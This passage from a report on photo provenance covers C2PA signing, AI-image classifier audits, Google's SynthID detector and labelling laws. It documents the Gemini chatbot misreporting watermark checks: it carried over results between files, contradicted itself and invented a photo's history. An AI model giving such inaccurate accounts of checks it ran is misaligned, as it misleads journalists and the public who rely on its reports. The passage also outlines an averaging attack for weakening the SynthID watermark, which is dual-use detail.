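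Revocation also failed to stop the fakes immediately. Cameras that did not connect to Nikon's service could go on signing. By default, common checking tools did not look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, so Horshack's pictures still passed. The pictures failed when he forced the tools to check. The specification lets a checker skip the online lookup and report that it did so. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the lookup the default.

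For a time, then, the same signed photo could pass in one tool and fail in another, so someone defending it and someone trying to discredit it could each have posted a screenshot as evidence.

### Security levels

C2PA now runs a conformance programme that certifies products, checking tools and certificate authorities, and grades how well a product protects the signing process. *Raising the bar for trust*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, reports that the programme began with two levels and that the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one.

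The authority writes the level into the certificate, so a checker can read it from any signed file. An individual device may have a lower level than the best its model can achieve, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Young and colleagues link these levels to version 2.3 of the specification, published in December 2025, and recommend that device makers use that version or a later one. But the levels belong to the conformance programme and do not appear in version 2.3's list of changes.

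Young and colleagues explain why devices differ so much. Administrators of a company's data centre have a reason to keep signing trustworthy. The owner of a personal computer can usually replace any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Current phones fall in between, because they can detect whether the owner has removed the built-in protections and can run the signing software where other apps can't reach it.

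The levels give a court or newspaper more information than a simple pass, but they have two weaknesses. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), an account of a talk given that May, applicants declared their own compliance when the programme started because audits would have delayed the launch. A level that mainly reflects how well a device protects its key and software also might not reveal a design mistake like Nikon's.

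Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how to display the levels to viewers, and expect platforms to make different choices. Some might hide manifests with a low level. That would protect viewers from false records made on insecure devices, but also hide genuine records that bystanders made on cheap phones.

### Footage that nobody signed

As signed pictures become more common, people may start to treat a missing signature as a warning. Young and colleagues raise this concern about ordinary people's footage of human rights abuses, and cite a March 2025 post in which WITNESS described a coming digital divide between content with and without provenance. In its guide, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but adds that it does not intend to create two tiers of media and that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has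 credentials.

How much a missing signature means depends on how many genuine recordings have one. If a share *s* of genuine recordings are signed and fakes never are, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by

1 / (1 − s)

If 5% of genuine recordings are signed, a missing signature raises the odds that a recording is not genuine by a factor of only 1.05, which is practically no evidence. If 90% are signed, it raises those odds tenfold.

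How much a missing signed record should raise suspicion depends on what share of pictures are signed among people in the same position as the person who filmed. Perhaps 90% of press photographs will be signed one day. Among the people who photographed blood on the pavements of Shiraz, the share may be close to zero, because they had older phones, had no connection or feared that a record would identify them. A missing record should then barely raise suspicion of their pictures (a factor of about 1), and a viewer who applied the press figure would be ten times too suspicious.

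Some features of the standard could narrow the gap. It does not require the photographer's name, and an editing tool can remove sensitive statements from a record while leaving a visible note that something is missing. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that removes details that could identify the person who filmed police violence. The group can still verify the record, which C2PA says makes a court more likely to admit the footage. The specification also lets a checker keep a private list of signers its user trusts, so an organisation could recognise the keys of witnesses it knows.

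All of these features require the witness to have a device that signs recordings and to know how to use it safely. Young and colleagues therefore argue that secure signing has to become widely available, including where internet access is interrupted. Until then, they say, checkers may need other forensic evidence and knowledge of the context to judge unsigned footage of abuses.

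## Tests of detection tools in public use

Few recordings carry a signed record, so people who doubt a picture usually upload it to a free checking tool. Journalists have tested two kinds of tool, commercial classifiers and the detector for Google's SynthID watermark. Both have flagged real photographs as AI-generated when, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to fool the tools.

### Five classifiers and fifteen war photographs

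In late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues audited five commercial classifiers for NewsGuard. They chose 15 authentic pictures of the US-Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered copies of each.

For the light edit, they asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary things in the background. For the heavy edit, they asked for a change that reversed the picture's meaning or invented a new one, such as a missile sinking a ship or smoke rising from a nuclear site. They ran all 45 pictures through the free or cheapest version of each classifier and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

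| Classifier | Untouched photos flagged | Lightly edited photos flagged | Heavily edited photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

NewsGuard published the light-edit results as percentages, from 27% to 93%, which convert to the counts shown. Its two figures for Hive's heavy-edit result conflict. It reports nine pictures, which would be 60%, but also 73.33%, which would be 11 pictures.

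The five tools wrongly flagged untouched photos in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%). ScamAI made six of those errors and two tools made none, so the average is a poor guide to any one tool's performance.

An accuser needs only one tool to be wrong, and can run a photo through all five and post whichever result suits them. Between six and ten of the 15 genuine photos would have given that person a false result to publish. The five tools agreed on only ten of the 45 pictures.

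### What a flag on an edited photo means

The light edit is close to what the official's allies might do to the bystander's frame. Three of the five classifiers flagged at least 12 of the 15 lightly edited photos, so a one-sentence request to a chatbot would usually have been enough to get a positive result from those three.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the tool is for. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that the company's model will classify a real picture as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter, because small enhancements leave traces just as large edits do. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said his company's basic model is meant to detect pictures that are fully generated or heavily edited, and that more advanced versions can catch lighter edits. The two companies' tools test for different things, but screenshots of their results look as though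 they tested for the same thing.

In the table, four of the five tools flagged lightly edited photos about as often as heavily edited ones. AI or Not, for example, flagged 13 photos with better lighting and 15 with invented content. A flag from these tools therefore gave the bystander almost no help in deciding whether AI had brightened the lamp or added the envelope of cash.

Hive and Sightengine did not flag any untouched photos, but they also missed the most heavily edited ones. Sightengine passed 10 of the 15 as real. The theory predicts this tradeoff between false positives and false negatives.

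### What fifteen photographs can show

With so few pictures, the error rate for any single tool is very uncertain. A classifier that wrongly flags one real photo in five would get all 15 right about 4% of the time. ScamAI's true error rate on photos like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Hive's error-free result has some outside support, because Hive also made almost no errors on the untouched real photos in Mavali and colleagues' test. NewsGuard did not try the calculated pixel changes that defeated Hive in that test.

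ScamAI's website gives a general accuracy of 95.3%, with a warning that accuracy varies by type of media. If the tool wrongly flagged only 5% of war photographs, it would make six or more mistakes in a sample of 15 only about once in 19,000 tries. Even this small sample therefore shows that the advertised figure doesn't apply to pictures like these, unless the 15 photos share some unusual feature.

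Rawad Baroud, ZeroGPT's chief executive, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make detectors flag real pictures as AI-generated, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. Ng said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real picture. If they are right, classifiers will do worst on the kind of image that people most want to dispute, especially the footage from Iran that people filmed in haste and sent through several apps.

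The audit has other limits. It included no wholly synthetic pictures, so it can't measure the tools' overall accuracy. It covered one war, and most of its photographs presumably came from professionals, unlike a bystander's video. NewsGuard also tested the cheapest versions of the tools. People arguing on social media probably use those versions, but a newsroom might pay for better ones.

### SynthID and its public detector

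A watermark detector looks for a signal that a company deliberately added, so it should make far fewer accidental errors than a classifier. But it can only find marks from companies that take part in its scheme. OpenAI joined Google's scheme in May 2026, and Nvidia and Kakao also take part.

Google had marked over 20 billion pieces of content with SynthID by the time it added a SynthID check to its Gemini chatbot app near the end of 2025, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By October 2026 the total was more than 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app together handle over a million requests a day. At that volume, even one false alarm in 100,000 would produce up to ten wrong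 results a day.

A positive result is worded more broadly than Google's advertising for the tool. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) introduces the site as a way to identify content "created" with AI from Google or its partners. Google's published sample result describes the file only as "made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since.

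For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok, which doesn't use SynthID. The site found no mark, rated it unlikely that a partner's AI had made the picture, and showed a warning that a company outside the scheme might have.

### The detector and the chatbot

Until October 2026, most people could not use Google's detector directly. They uploaded a file to Gemini and asked about it. The chatbot had to decide whether to run a check, run it on the right file and report the result. An error at any step looked to the user like an error in the watermark.

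*Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes a test published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, whose staff had got contradictory answers about one video. Schenk used four files: an AI picture of a robot, an AI video of the same robot, and a phone photo and phone video of a real person. In each of four separate chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked Gemini whether it had a SynthID mark, then uploaded a second file and asked again.

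Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when it checked the second. It reported the real person as marked if the robot came first, and the robot as clean if the real person came first. Colleagues got the same result with other files, including when the first was a picture and the second a video. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

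These results give no evidence that the detector itself misread a file. Before the fix, though, anyone could have got a false positive for any genuine photo by uploading a marked AI picture first, then posted a screenshot of only the second answer. This would have taken no skill and left the photo unaltered. Repeating the check in a new chat is worthwhile because it would have given the right answer.

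A case from January 2026 is harder to explain. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest, although the Homeland Security Secretary had already posted the same scene with her face composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the tearful version with Gemini on the same day:

- In the first, Gemini answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the tearful picture and in a cropped copy, and that the composed version looked like the original.
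- In the second, it did not mention SynthID and called the tearful picture an authentic photograph. It also described her as looking stoic, which fits the other version.
- In the third, it answered that SynthID showed no use of Google's AI.

The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer. Google's staff could not reproduce that answer, and the reporters had not kept the exact wording of their question. Either the first result was a false positive or the third missed a real mark, and nobody outside the company could check the file another way to find out which.

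The second answer looks like a fault in the chatbot, because the text described the wrong picture and cited no check. The other two answers could come from the chatbot or the detector. The first may still be wrong even though the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, because another company's tool could have made the change.

Novak found another kind of error on the day the public detector opened. Gemini correctly identified a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course as AI-generated. But its response also described the picture as a real photograph of the two men from March 2024 with the mascot inserted, and gave a location. Novak could not find such a photograph. A watermark detector could not have supplied that history, so the chatbot must have produced it.

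The public website runs the check without a chatbot, so its results should be easier to repeat. Many people will still ask Gemini, because Google still offers the check there, along with a separate check for Content Credentials. A screenshot of a Gemini chat is weaker evidence than a website result that others can reproduce from the same file.

### Real photographs that test positive

Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the pictures said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

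Full Fact is right to be cautious in calling the pictures "apparently real". The detector may have found a mark that was not there, or someone may have edited a picture with an AI tool without the politician knowing, in which case the mark was genuine. The update suggests a problem in the detector or in how it reported results, but it doesn't by itself show what happened to each picture. Five cases are also too few to estimate how often the detector is wrong.

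Politicians' staff sometimes alter photographs without thinking of them as fakes. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a picture that John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shared after a press event in Edinburgh. The writing on the signs was garbled in his picture but clear in agency photos of almost the same scene. The party did not answer directly when Full Fact asked about AI. A spokesperson said that someone had quickly edited the picture to enhance a billboard in bright sunlight, and that the people in it were "100% real".

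That may be true, but a politician who had fabricated a crowd would claim the same thing. The agency photos settled the question, as the second photographer's pictures did for the Tehran strike.

Another complaint comes from the photographer Georg Berg (2026), who describes in *Novel Vulnerability Report* how he uploaded a portrait to Gemini in February. He had taken it with a Canon camera and adjusted exposure and sharpness in parts of it with Adobe's Lightroom, using no generative tools. Gemini labeled most or all of the picture as edited or generated by Google's AI, even though the file carried a signed Adobe record of the manual edits.

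Berg argues that the detector mistook sharpened textures, such as a beard, for a watermark, and proposes that Google check any signed editing record before reporting a positive result. Google's programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities rejected the submission. The proposal is sensible, since the record would at least have shown viewers that a camera photo existed. The technical explanation is much weaker, because it came from the same conversation with Gemini, and a chatbot cannot reliably explain why a detector returned a result.

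Berg's case therefore doesn't show whether the detector misclassified the photo or the chatbot misreported the check. Berg offered Google the original camera file, and an independent test of that file on the public website would be more informative than the chat log.

These cases are still less alarming than NewsGuard's results for classifiers, the worst of which flagged six of 15 genuine photos. The reported SynthID errors are a handful among a very large number of checks, though people rarely notice or report a false result about a picture nobody disputes.

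### Has anyone copied SynthID?

In April 2026 a software developer who posts as Aloshdenny said he had reverse-engineered SynthID, so that people could strip the watermark from AI pictures or insert it into others. Weatherbed (2026) examined the claim for The Verge in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*

The developer had Gemini generate 200 plain black or white pictures. These had no scene to hide a faint pattern, which he took to be the watermark. He averaged the pictures to estimate the pattern, then partly subtracted it from other images. Yang and colleagues had tested the same averaging attack on academic watermarks, but with varied pictures instead of blank ones.

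He said he could not delete the mark, only confuse the detector until it failed, and he praised the system's design. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that people without technical skill could not use it to remove or add the mark.

Someone defending a real photograph needs to know whether the mark can be inserted into one, but Weatherbed's article describes no test of this. The developer's comparison pictures show a mark that he had weakened, not a genuine photo that tested positive after he added the mark. Khan's statement is also only about removal, so it is not evidence that insertion fails.

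Partial removal also doesn't imply that insertion would work, because an attacker can remove a mark just by damaging it enough, but forging one requires supplying enough of the right signal for the detector to accept it. If SynthID adapts its signal to each picture, a pattern taken from blank images may match a street scene poorly, just as averaging failed against the watermarks that change from picture to picture.

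Still, a pattern that recurs across 200 pictures would give a forger a useful start, if it is part of the watermark and not some other trace of the generator. EBU Spotlight notes that internet users have built several tools that they say remove SynthID, so people are studying the signal.

The attack on Amazon's watermark remains the best evidence that a commercial watermark can be forged. SynthID may be harder to copy, but Google's assurance alone is not enough to show that. Now that SynthID's detector is public, researchers can run the missing test of whether its watermark can be forged, and so can people who would not publish the result.

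### Fakes that SynthID exposed

SynthID has also worked as Google intended. Senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and then largely stayed out of public view. A picture that seemed to show him in bed, in distress and covered in tubes, went viral on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture and reported that it was AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). The mark had survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms.

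The Next Web calls this the first high-profile success, but The Intercept mentions an earlier one involving a fake picture of federal agents arresting the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In September 2026 a picture of the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf turned out to carry a mark from OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026).

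In each case the mark was good evidence that an AI tool had processed the picture, but more evidence is needed to show that the scene never happened. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google said the mark can't distinguish a new picture from an altered one.

The McConnell picture was almost certainly fake, although he really was in hospital. A lightly edited copy of a genuine photo would have given the same positive result.

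Each correct exposure probably teaches people to trust a positive result a little more, which would make a false or misleading one more persuasive.

### Laws on marks and checkers

Governments have begun to require both marks and public detectors. California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must place a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and offer a free public tool for checking whether the company's system created or altered a file.

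The hidden disclosure has to identify the company, the system version, the time and the individual file, as far as technically feasible. Those details could help the bystander show that the AI copy came later than the original.

Public detectors also help forgers, who can use them to test their work. The Act lets companies reasonably limit access when there is a demonstrable risk to the security of their system, which could allow quotas like Google's.

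An amendment extends the Act to other companies. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms have to show users the provenance data they detect and may not knowingly strip it. Makers of cameras and phones have to let users embed a record of capture in their photos and recordings, on devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. This last duty may help people with genuine recordings most, because it would bring signing at capture to ordinary phones, though only as people replace their current ones.

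Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A provisional deal between the European Parliament and the Council in May 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

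Article 50 exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Brightening a lamp could fall under that exemption, so the law may not require a mark on the official's copy. A company could still add one.

The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, asked providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark and to offer free detectors. Young and colleagues want public tools to compare a file with its signed record before they display any verdict, and using both the metadata and the watermark would make that possible.

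Neither the California Act nor Article 50 makes it an offence to put an AI company's mark on a real photograph. They impose duties on companies that make or use AI systems, on platforms and on device makers. A requirement that marking be "reliable" could be read to include resistance to forgery, but regulators would have to decide that.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels on AI-generated content, or to provide tools for doing so. They also forbid using improper labels to harm other people's rights. On their face, the rules cover an official who has a genuine video labelled as synthetic. But they can only be enforced against an identified forger, and nobody has identified the person who edited a third leg onto the injured man in Gaza.
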